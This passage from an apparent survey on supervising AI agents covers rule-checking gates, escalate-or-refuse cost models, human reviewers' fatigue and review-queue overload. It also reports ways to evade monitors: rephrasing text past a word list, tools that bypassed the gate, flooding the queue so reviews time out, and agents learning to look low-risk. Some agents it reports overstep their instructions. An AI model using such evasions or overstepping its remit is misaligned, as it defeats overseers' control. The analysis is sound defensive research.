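| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking with a warning improved compliance for five models but raised the share of correct answers by only about two percentage points on average. The agents rarely repeated a blocked call, so most of them apparently responded to the warning. TRAC's reminders are similar but come before the agent proposes a violating action.

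The soft block gave three models their lowest score. Elkoussy and Perez explain that a run can't recover from its mistakes once it has ended. The score also counts the steps left undone as violations. The tools in this test only did arithmetic, so an interrupted run couldn't damage anything. Ending a run early could do more harm when the tools work with real databases or payments.

### Escalating or refusing a presumed violation

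A gate's decision is harder when its evidence is weak. Suppose the agent proposes the deletion after an ambiguous message that is probably not an approval. The gate can refuse the deletion or escalate it to a person. Escalation pauses at least that action, and it can also settle the verdict if the reviewer finds out what the message meant. The company should decide in advance whether a reviewer's permission counts as an approval under rule 1. If it doesn't, the monitor will report a violation for a deletion that a reviewer allowed.

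Kekatos and colleagues compared the two responses in their study of agents that plan medical evacuations and supply convoys. Their system splits each rule into up to three aspects and checks each with a separate monitor:

- **Spatial:** where an aircraft may fly, or which computers may receive a record.
- **Temporal:** which authorisations must come first, and how recent they must be.
- **Semantic:** what a text says, such as whether a cargo description mentions ammunition.

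In one scenario, an agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a lawful route across the front line, and changes the cargo list so that its free text mentions ammunition. It then asks to cross the line. Each call looks acceptable by itself, but a marked aircraft must not carry weapons across the line. The system applies this rule only once the spatial monitor reports that the aircraft is crossing, because applying it earlier would also block lawful flights.

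Each monitor returns one of the four RV-LTL verdicts, with "presumably" marking a heuristic judgement, such as a match with a list of suspicious words. The system combines the verdicts by taking the most serious one, in this order:

satisfied < presumably satisfied < presumably violated < violated

A heuristic can flag a suspected violation but not a definite one. The system also reports which monitors determined the verdict, so an operator can tell whether a refusal was based on the route, a missing authorisation or the wording of a document.

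Before executing a call, the system applies it to a shadow state, a copy of its world model. It evaluates the rules there, reverses the change, and executes the call only if the combined verdict permits it. A refused call therefore has no effects to undo. This depends on the world model predicting the call's effects correctly, which is easier in a simulation than with real tools.

Kekatos and colleagues tested two policies. Both refuse definite violations. The first escalates presumed violations to an operator, and the second refuses them too. The test for each of the two military settings contained nine attacks and nine harmless runs, and the results were the same in both:

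| Monitoring | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless runs with a refused call |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0% |
| check of each call without any history | 67% | 33% |
| one aspect | 78% | 0% |
| best pair of aspects | 33% | 0% |
| all three, presumed violations escalated | 11% | 0% |
| all three, presumed violations refused | 0% | 0% |

The difference between the two policies comes from one attack. Only the word list identified the protected record, which had no official marking, so the verdict was "presumably violated". Under the first policy, the system escalated the call, and the study counted that as a success for the attacker. If an operator had then refused the call, the attack would have failed and both policies would have scored 0%. The harmless runs didn't test whether refusing has a downside, because none of them led to a presumed violation. This test therefore gives no reason to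 prefer one policy to the other.

The researchers also designed the attacks to match their own rules. With only nine attacks, an observed success rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 30%. The second setting adds little evidence because its attacks are deliberate copies of those in the first.

To get firmer figures, Kekatos and colleagues generated 400 further runs in each setting by varying details such as distances, authorisation times and the wording of documents. The system missed no attacks and refused no harmless runs. But the generated attacks belong to the same families as the original ones, so they don't show how the system would handle a new kind of attack. Generating runs also exposed a fault that the hand-written tests had missed. An early version refused all 33 harmless runs in which the agent opened an authorised data channel, because two parts of the program looked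 up the authorisation under different names.

A small test used a real language model, Llama 3.2 3B, as the planner. When its input contained a malicious instruction, it reached the forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the gate and in none of 12 with it. The gate refused an average of 2.4 calls per run with a malicious instruction and 4.6 per run without one. The planner could try other calls after a refusal, but the refusals still added work in runs that mostly would have caused no violation without the gate.

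The largest test used 400 simulated evacuations and a scripted planner that always tried the fastest medical facility first and had no information about the rules for sharing records. Without the gate, the planner delivered the casualty record in every run, but 77% of runs violated a rule. With the gate, there were no violations, and the planner delivered the record in 85% of runs.

The gate refused at least one call in 308 runs. In 248 of them, the planner used the reason for the refusal to find a compliant solution, such as choosing another facility or requesting an authorisation. In the other 60, it gave up because it couldn't reach any facility allowed to receive the record. Those deliveries should have been blocked, so the drop to 85% doesn't mean that the gate made mistakes. A language model might recover less often, because the scripted planner's responses to refusals were written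 for this gate.

The two policies performed identically in these 400 runs. All the protected records had explicit markings, so no presumed violations arose and the system had nothing to escalate.

Kekatos and colleagues then looked for ways around the gate. They found that the rules were correct, but three tools, for creating, copying and summarising records, could put a record on a forbidden computer without going through the gate for the spatial check. They fixed this and added a test that tries to put a record in a forbidden place with every tool that could do so, and passes only if the gate refuses each time. A company could test rule 1 the same way by attempting an unapproved deletion, in a test environment, with every tool that can delete records, including the command line.

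## Choosing between continuing, refusing, pausing and escalating

A gate can refuse any action that would prove a violation, but most actions in a run leave the verdict undecided, so the overseer needs a policy for them. The simplest policies always continue, always refuse or always escalate when the verdict is undecided.

### Three default policies

One policy is to let the agent continue until there is proof of a violation. The best argument for it is that an undecided verdict is not evidence against the agent. Rule 1, which forbids deletion before approval, is undecided at the start of every migration, including those that go perfectly, and an approval usually settles it. The policy is safe for rule 1 if the record is clear and every deletion passes through a gate.

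A rule that lets the agent continue unless the monitor can prove a violation fails when the evidence is weak. Suppose an agent proposes deleting a company's records, and the person who must approve the deletion has written, "Fine by me, once you've checked the copy." The monitor can't prove that this message wasn't approval, so the deletion goes ahead, and the company loses the records because nobody clarified the message.

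*Refuse until there is proof of compliance.* This policy puts the burden of proof on the agent, which makes sense where mistakes are permanent. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit every later correction, so its harm includes the harm from everything it leads to. After the ambiguous message, the policy works well because it blocks the deletion until the person clearly approves it.

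But no prefix can prove compliance with rule 2, which requires the agent to close any access it opens. An overseer who demanded that proof would refuse the snapshot that begins every migration, and so would stop every run. The company could require proof only for deletions, but it would then need a way to decide which actions should be treated so strictly.

Escalating every open verdict lets a person find out things the trace doesn't contain, for instance by phoning the approver. But rule 2 is open at all five steps of the migration, so a reviewer would receive five cases per run and couldn't settle the rule in any of them. If each review costs $30 and wrongly stops a good run 5% of the time, the five reviews cost $150 and, if the errors are independent, stop 23% of good migrations.

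*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, but the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask about the other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. An agent that acts at random with probability a gets both right with probability a(1 − a), which is at most 25%.

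The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. Stronger models have come out since. In some failures, the agent told the user about a problem too late. For example, an agent would cancel a flight, discover there was no suitable replacement, and only then tell the user.

### A choice based on costs

An overseer can instead compare what each response is likely to cost. Take the deletion that the agent proposes after the ambiguous message, and let p be the chance that it violates rule 1. The following figures are invented:

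- An unapproved deletion does $20,000 of harm.
- A completed migration is worth $500.
- A review costs $30.
- The reviewer catches 90% of violations and wrongly stops 5% of good runs. Real reviewers may do worse.

The natural baseline is an overseer who always stops bad deletions and never stops good ones. Measured against that, the expected costs are:

- **Continue:** the harm occurs with probability p, which costs 20,000p.
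- **Refuse:** the company loses the value of the task if the deletion was legitimate, which costs 500(1 − p).
- **Escalate:** the company pays for the review, for the violations that the reviewer misses and for the good runs that the reviewer stops. This comes to 30 + 0.1 × 20,000p + 0.05 × 500(1 − p), or 55 + 1,975p.

Continuing and escalating cost the same when 20,000p = 55 + 1,975p, which gives a p of about 0.3%. Escalating and refusing cost the same when 55 + 1,975p = 500 − 500p, which gives a p of about 18%. The overseer should therefore continue below 0.3%, escalate between 0.3% and 18%, and refuse above 18%.

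| Chance of violation | Continue | Escalate | Refuse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 | $57 | $500 | continue |
| 5% | $1,000 | $154 | $475 | escalate |
| 30% | $6,000 | $648 | $350 | refuse |

If no reviewer is available, the choice is between continuing and refusing, and the limit is 500/20,500, or about 2.4%.

The limits depend heavily on the harm. Suppose the company can restore the records from the snapshot within minutes, so that an unapproved deletion costs only $200. Continuing then costs 200p and escalating costs 55 − 5p. The two are equal when 205p = 55, so escalation starts only near 27%. For any harm H, the overseer should continue below 55/(0.9H + 25) and refuse above 445/(0.1H + 475):

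| Harm | Continue below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 27% | 90% |
| $20,000 | 0.3% | 18% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.006% | 0.4% |

In the last row, the overseer should refuse at a risk of only 0.4%, because a reviewer who misses one violation in ten is no longer good enough.

Refusing an action also doesn't have to end the task. In the simulated evacuations by Kekatos and colleagues, four-fifths of the runs with a refusal still ended in a compliant delivery, and the gate added a median of two tool calls. A refused migration agent could ask the person for a clear approval and try again. If that rescued four out of five good migrations, the expected loss from refusing would be only 100(1 − p), and the overseer should refuse when p is above about 2% instead of 18%. So refusals that include a reason can replace many reviews.

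In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a simpler limit for an agent that either acts on its own prediction or hands the decision to a person. The agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − (review cost / error cost). With the figures above, it should escalate when its risk of being wrong exceeds 30/20,000, or 0.15%. This limit assumes that the reviewer never makes mistakes. Allowing for a reviewer who misses some violations and stops some good runs doubles the limit to 0.3%.

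Whether the reviewer checks the work or takes it over matters even more. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proposes a model in which a stronger agent takes over the task and succeeds with a fixed probability, however likely the original agent was to succeed. If that probability is 90% and the costs are as before, handing over at the last step is worthwhile only when the original agent's risk of failure exceeds about 10%. Below that, the replacement is more likely to fail than the original agent. So a company can't use a risk threshold meant for handing over work to decide when work should be checked.

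### How to establish a risk below 0.3%

A monitor can't establish that a risk is below 0.3% from a few sampled continuations. If 20 samples contain no violation, the 95% Wilson interval reaches 16%, which covers most of the range in which the overseer should escalate. The monitor would need 1,256 samples without a violation to bring the interval's upper end below 0.3%.

An overseer who only wants to minimize expected loss needs fewer samples. If every level of risk is equally likely before sampling, the expected risk after n clean samples is 1/(n + 2). This falls below the limit at 326 samples, which is still a lot of computation before a single step.

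Sampling continuations works better for estimating averages over many runs than for deciding about one. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses five continuations per estimate to compare supervisors on dozens of runs. For a single decision, five clean continuations are still compatible with a risk of up to 43%.

Sampling doesn't help with the ambiguous message, because the doubt is about what the person meant, and the agent's future outputs contain no information about that.

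In practice, a company can assume a risk this low only if the system is built to keep it low or a long history of comparable runs supports the estimate. For example, a tool that can only read records can't delete them, and a database that accepts deletions only with a valid approval ticket makes an unapproved deletion nearly impossible. Without such a design or history, the company should escalate or refuse a $20,000 risk almost every time under the cost model.

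Small risks also add up. In the runs that Canale and Soulis used to compare supervisors, an agent was about to do something irreversible 17 times on average. If each action carried a 0.3% risk of harm, the whole run would have a 5% chance of causing harm. If that harm cost $20,000, the expected loss would be about $1,000 for a task worth $500. An overseer who checks only one action at a time would let all 17 through, so the company also needs a limit for the whole run.

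### What waiting is worth

So far, the overseer has had to decide immediately. Suppose the risk that the message was not an approval is 5%. If the deletion is the agent's next action, escalating is cheapest, at $154. But suppose the agent will first run a read-only search of the company's ticket system. There is a 90% chance that it will find a ticket confirming the approval, and the risk will fall to zero. Otherwise, it will find nothing, and the risk will rise to 50%.

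If the ticket exists, the overseer lets the deletion through at no cost. If it doesn't, refusing costs 500 × 0.5 = $250. The expected cost of waiting one step is 0.1 × 250 = $25, and waiting saves $129.

The expected risk is still 5% (0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 50%). Shaikh proves that the expected risk never changes if the probability is computed correctly. Waiting doesn't make the agent safer on average, but it lets the overseer respond differently to good and bad cases. It doesn't help if the response would be the same in both. For example, if the search could only move the risk to 2% or 8%, the overseer would escalate after either result, and the expected cost would still be $154.

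Deciding when to stop gathering evidence and act is called an optimal stopping problem. Its solution works backwards from the last possible moment. Let step T be the one just before the deletion, and let κ be the cost of waiting for one more step. At step T, the lowest expected cost is

V_T(p) = min{20,000p, 55 + 1,975p, 500(1 − p)}

At any earlier step t, with p′ for the risk after the next step, it is

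V_t(p) = min{55 + 1,975p, 500(1 − p), κ + E[V_{t+1}(p′)]}

where E means the average over what the next step may reveal. The overseer waits as long as the last term is the smallest. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) reaches a similar rule for agents that choose how many tools to acquire: stop once the expected gain from continuing is no longer positive.

Shaikh tested switching from a small coding model to a larger one partway through an answer. At equal cost, this gave better results than waiting until the small model had finished to decide whether to switch. However, the test used the same limit at every step, so it doesn't show how much the backward calculation would add.

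In Shaikh's model, the agent can't do any harm before it gives its answer. An agent with tools can do harm at any step, so the overseer can safely wait only until the commitment point of the first irreversible action. *PROVISO* (2026) uses "commitment point" to mean the moment after the model proposes an action and before the software runs it.

A pause extends that moment by delaying the action. When the missing evidence is a person's reply that should arrive within the hour, holding the deletion is worthwhile if the delay costs less than the $129 that the evidence saves. If no such evidence is on the way, pausing may yield no new information.

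Sometimes the overseer has to act earlier. A reviewer who needs an hour can't answer in time if rule 3 gives the agent only seven minutes to close the access. The overseer should then ask the reviewer before the agent opens the access, or close the access during the review. Grosen and colleagues' time-horizon verdicts show how long a review can take before the agent could miss a deadline.

In experiments by Canale and Soulis, a language model supervised agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could let the action through or replace it with another, but it could intervene only once per run. It watched 62 runs that were going to fail and 25 that were going to succeed, without being told which were which. The score was the agent's success rate after the intervention minus its success rate when it continued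 from the same point with its own action.

| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs, in percentage points | Interventions in 25 successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 |

GPT-6.1 Sol intervened earliest, on average about a third of the way through the available moments. Its gain was 14.5 points lower than when it diagnosed the same failed runs afterwards. Most of its interventions made the agent read a document or an order, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. This supports waiting for the decisive action, but GPT-6.1 Sol chose a different kind of intervention from the others, so timing may not explain the whole gap. The needless interventions did almost no damage to successful runs, partly because the agents could carry on afterwards.

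### Which actions are irreversible

The last safe moment depends on which actions the company can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes, from R0 for calls that only read to R4 for disclosures to outsiders and for any call that the classifier doesn't recognise. For a call to count as exactly reversible, three conditions must hold:

- The system has a complete record of the earlier state.
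- Whoever is acting already has the right to restore it, without help from anyone else.
- No outsider has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

The snapshot meets the first condition for the deletion in the migration. But the agent may lack permission to write the records back, and a customer may already have heard that their account doesn't exist.

*POLAR* (2026) gives each action a graded reversibility score. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish between reversible actions, actions that can only be compensated for, and irreversible actions. They prove that if a user changes the instructions partway through, earlier actions that conflict with the new instructions cause an unavoidable loss if they can only be compensated for. If the conflicting actions are irreversible, the agent cannot meet the new instructions in full. A more capable agent could not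 avoid these limits, because they follow from the actions available.

Escalating every action that is hard to undo would be simpler than estimating p. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs through a gate that requires approval for actions in the three highest classes. In the 1,209 harmless runs, it would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. At $30 a review, that comes to $47 per run, nearly a tenth of what the migration is worth. This may be acceptable for deletions but wasteful for calls that rarely go wrong.

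The classes are also open to dispute. One of the researchers reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and the new ratings matched the original ratings for only 75. Of the other 73, 67 were rated higher than before.

A gate can also require evidence from the agent before involving a person. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. The paper's gate held back deletions and reversals until either the agent cited new evidence that others could check or the user confirmed the request. This cut harmful corrections by about 72%, although many agents still admitted to mistakes they hadn't made.

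### Leaving the choice to the agent

A company could put the costs into the prompt and let the agent decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was and recorded when the model escalated. GPT-5-mini began acting on its own when the rule was about 53% accurate, while GPT-5-nano did so only at about 91%. Two models tended to escalate at any accuracy. Neither size nor model family explained the differences.

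Without that information, the models had to rely on their own confidence, and they were overconfident in 66% of the cases the researchers examined. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error cost four times as much as a review only raised its rate of correct choices from 62% to 64%. Adding extended reasoning as well raised it to 79%.

Training the same model to calculate the expected costs step by step raised its score to nearly 100%, but only when the prompt stated the accuracy. When the prompt omitted it, the model made up a figure and its score fell to about 84%. Ordinary software can do the calculation without any training, so the remaining difficulty is estimating the risk.

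Agents may also fail to act on a correct judgement. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that small models correctly judged when a source had stopped providing useful evidence but kept querying it. When the call limit was doubled, some models made 61% to 71% more calls without any gain. The problem disappeared when the surrounding software ended the search based on the models' own judgements. For the same reason, the limits of 0.3% and 18% belong in the gate, where the agent can't ignore them.

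### Objections to the cost model

Nobody knows p exactly, but the overseer only needs to know which range it falls in. The upper limit of the range for escalating is about 60 times the lower limit. An overseer who believes the risk is between 1% and 10% should escalate, whatever the exact figure.

If even that is impossible, the overseer can compare the worst cases, which cost $500 for refusing, $2,030 for escalating and $20,000 for continuing. An overseer who considered only the worst case would therefore refuse every such deletion. The same reasoning doesn't always favour refusing, though. With a harm of $200, it favours escalating, which costs at most $55.

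Some harms, such as a leak of medical records, have no accepted price, but the company can do the calculation in reverse. With the same reviewer, letting an action through at a risk of 0.1% makes sense only if the harm is below about $61,000. If nobody in the company would defend that figure, the action should go to a reviewer. For some harms, the company may decide that no benefit justifies the risk and forbid the action. It can't make that decision with the cost model, but it can use the model to see how many good runs the ban would stop.

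The limits may also become unreliable once agents adapt to them. If training rewards an agent for avoiding reviews, it may learn to look like a 0.2% risk without becoming any safer. Attackers can adapt too. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that rephrasing a document to avoid the words on their list would defeat that part of their monitor.

One remedy is to send a random 5% of the actions below the limit to a reviewer. That costs about $2.75 per action and catches 4.5% of the violations among them. An agent that attempted 20 violations would have a 60% chance of being caught at least once. The reviews would also show whether actions rated at 0.2% really go wrong that rarely. Random checks give little protection against a single disastrous action, so the gate should require a clear approval for any action that could be disastrous, however low the estimated risk.

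### A decision table

The right response depends on why the verdict is open, on whether the company can undo the agent's next action and on how much time is left:

| Why the verdict is open | Next action is reversible | Next action is irreversible | A deadline is close |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Future:** the deciding event hasn't happened yet | Continue, and check again before the first irreversible action. | Refuse if the action would prove a violation. Otherwise, compare the costs. | Have the surrounding software do what the rule still requires, then pause or escalate. |
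| **Evidence:** it is unclear what has already happened | Continue while someone looks for the missing evidence. | Hold the action and ask whoever has the answer. If no answer comes, compare the costs. | Ask early enough to get an answer in time. If none comes, refuse the action. |
| **Permanent:** no event can settle the rule | Continue, and keep track of what the agent still has to do. | Ignore the verdict, and compare the costs of this particular action. | Send the run to a reviewer if an obligation is still open when the time runs out. |

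More than one row can apply at once. When the agent proposes the deletion after the ambiguous message, rule 1 is undecided because the evidence is weak, and rule 2 is permanently undecided. The gate should hold the deletion while the person explains the message. Rule 2 gives no reason to stop the agent. However, access is still open, so the surrounding software should close it if the person's reply may take longer than the ten minutes rule 3 allows.

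## What happens when open cases go to people

The cost model in the previous section assumed a reviewer who answers immediately and catches 90% of violations. In practice, people approve almost everything agent software asks them about, and cases pile up when there are more than reviewers can handle. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, whose developers have published figures on how users respond to approval requests.

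### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

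Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Plans also give users more to disagree with than commands do. The steps users take to avoid prompts are better evidence. About half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff let the company's coding agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python". Such a rule would let a migration agent delete records through a script without a prompt.

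*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports fall into both groups). For example, approving a routine-looking prompt to run "python3 setup.py" permits whatever the script contains.

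People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, although people who reach 750 sessions within a few months may have worked differently from the start. Interrupting works well when the agent is editing a file under version control, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted something that nobody can restore.

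The agent can also start an escalation. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were requests for approval.

### Replacing prompts with a classifier

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have used auto mode by default. In this mode, a language model decides about most actions that would once have produced a prompt:

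1. Tools that only read, and edits inside the project folder, run without a check.
2. For other actions, a fast classifier answers "block" or "allow" and leans towards blocking.
3. If it answers "block", the same model reasons about the action at length and makes the final decision.
4. If the action stays blocked, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

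The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so neither the agent's arguments for approval nor hostile instructions in a web page or file reach it.

The longer reasoning step cut the false alarm rate on 10,000 real tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the 17% figure runs from about 9% to 30%.

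In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to have its history overwritten. An ambiguous approval of the deletion in the migration could cause the same mistake, so this kind of classifier is weakest at judging whether the user consented, which rule 1 depends on.

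OpenAI's Auto-review works in a similar way. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and its access to the network. When it wants to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies the request. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but they went to the reviewing agent instead, which denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

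| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 0.4% of real tool calls | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Missed actions beyond the user's instructions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Missed attacks | 5.7% of synthetic data thefts | 0.7% of synthetic cases of planted instructions |

These figures don't show which system is better, because the test cases differ. OpenAI also counts the user's approval as the correct answer when it calculates its false alarm rate. Since users approve nearly everything, some of those "false alarms" may have been justified. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people could still mislead Auto-review and that it offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

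Even a low false alarm rate can fill a reviewer's queue with harmless cases. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's error rates, the classifier would block about eight of them and 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be wrong. Sending each blocked action back to the agent first spares reviewers most of these cases.

Anthropic also compared auto mode's classifier with people in a coding study of 1,053 paid testers. The software replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

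The comparison probably makes people look worse than they would be at work. The testers were using an environment built for the study, so none of their own code was at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It gives no false alarm rate for this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the testers' 13.6% catch rate is far below the 90% in the cost model. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of violations would reduce a 5% risk only to 4.3%.

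Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

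### How well reviewers find errors

People who supervise machines are prone to automation bias, which means accepting a system's output without checking it independently. They are also prone to alarm fatigue, which means paying less attention after many alarms that needed no response. In Anthropic's test, people caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not the low rate at the start.

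In a longer study, *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviews were by 400 people over seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in each person's first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. The agents may have improved, though, and the study has no direct measure of the quality of their code.

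Controlled experiments avoid that problem by planting the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers tasks to complete with a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company can't use a reviewer's confidence to decide which approvals need a second review.

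The time spent on a task was more informative. Programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time went into the repair itself. A visible failure also seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between.

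Better displays can speed up human review without making it much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent's work, each with 12 participants. The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's procedure seemed reasonable.

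It isn't enough for a monitor to pick out the right cases, either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The study compared three arrangements:

| Who decides which actions need approval | Prompts per person | Share of prompted excess actions that people approved |
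|---|---|---|
| nobody: every action needs it | 18 | 40% |
| a language model | 10 | 46% |
| the participant, through rules set in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

The language model escalated all seven excess actions, and participants approved nearly half of them. Fewer prompts didn't lead to closer scrutiny here. But some of the excess actions were almost harmless (most participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight), and a simulation gives people little reason to refuse. When participants set their own rules, they mostly chose "ask me", which postponed the decision.

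Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent on a website were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they ended tasks when the agent did something unexpected. But they also paid less attention to the parts of the page that the agent wasn't using. Deception by the agent itself is much harder to notice. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of the 303 people tested noticed that an attacker had compromised their agent.

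### When the queue grows

Suppose a company has 1,000 runs a day with 40 tool calls each, and its monitors escalate 1% of the calls to people. At three minutes each, those 400 cases would take 20 hours to review. In OpenAI's example, people had to approve 7.2% of actions under manual approval. At that rate, the company would have 2,880 cases and 144 hours of work a day. At the 0.03% that Auto-review passed on to people, it would have 12 cases and 36 minutes of work.

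Twenty hours of work does not mean that three reviewers with eight-hour shifts can answer every case promptly. Suppose all the cases arrive during one shift, at 50 an hour. Each reviewer can handle 20 an hour, so three can handle 60. Because cases arrive irregularly, several may come at once and have to wait. If arrivals are random and review times vary randomly around three minutes, the average wait is

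C / (cμ − λ)

where λ is the number of cases per hour, c the number of reviewers, μ the number of cases each can handle per hour, and C the probability that all of them are busy when a case arrives. This is a standard result from queueing theory, and C comes from what is known as the Erlang C formula. For 50 cases an hour, C is 0.70, and the average wait is 0.70/10 of an hour, or about four minutes.

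| Calls escalated | Cases per hour | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 83% | 4 minutes |
| 1.1% | 55 | 92% | 10 minutes |
| 1.16% | 58 | 97% | 28 minutes |
| 1.2% or more | 60 or more | 100% | grows without limit |

A small rise in the escalation rate therefore multiplies the delay. At 50 cases an hour, a fourth reviewer would cut the wait to about 40 seconds but would be idle more than a third of the time, and a company that wants quick answers has to pay for that time.

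The average wait also doesn't show how many urgent cases are reviewed too late. If a case joins the queue when the migration agent opens access, it can wait at most seven minutes, because rule 3 sets a ten-minute limit and the review takes three. Even at 50 cases an hour, about 22% of cases would wait longer than that. Reviewers could take urgent cases first, but other cases would then wait longer.

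Agents also work at night. If the 400 cases arrived evenly over 24 hours and the reviewers worked for eight, about 267 cases would be waiting in the morning. Three reviewers would need more than six hours to clear them while also handling new ones. Yu and colleagues found that the median time from submission to review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours as people reviewed more of the agents' code. They think most of the extra time was spent in the queue.

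Reviewers under pressure may save time by checking less, which hides the overload. Three minutes per case is optimistic if a reviewer has to read a long trace. At six minutes each, 400 cases would take 40 hours.

### What happens when nobody answers

A case in the queue can hold up the agent, so the company needs a time-out and a default action for when it expires. Without a time-out, the agent could wait indefinitely, possibly with the database open.

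If the default is to allow an action when its review times out, the gate stops working whenever the queue is overloaded. An attacker who controlled an agent could exploit this by raising so many cases that the review of a deletion timed out. If the default is to refuse, overload causes unfinished tasks instead of unapproved deletions, which is usually better when the action is irreversible. The cost model supports refusing when no reviewer is available and the risk is above about 2.4%. When Claude Code runs without a user present, it ends the process once the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total.

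In the migration, the default should also include closing the access before rule 3's deadline. For an action the company can easily undo, such as saving a second snapshot, the default can be to continue.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends holding only the steps that depend on the action under review. The migration agent could continue checking the copy while the deletion waited. The paper also recommends rechecking those steps against the current situation once an answer arrives. An approval that comes an hour late may refer to records that someone has since changed.

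### What an escalation should contain

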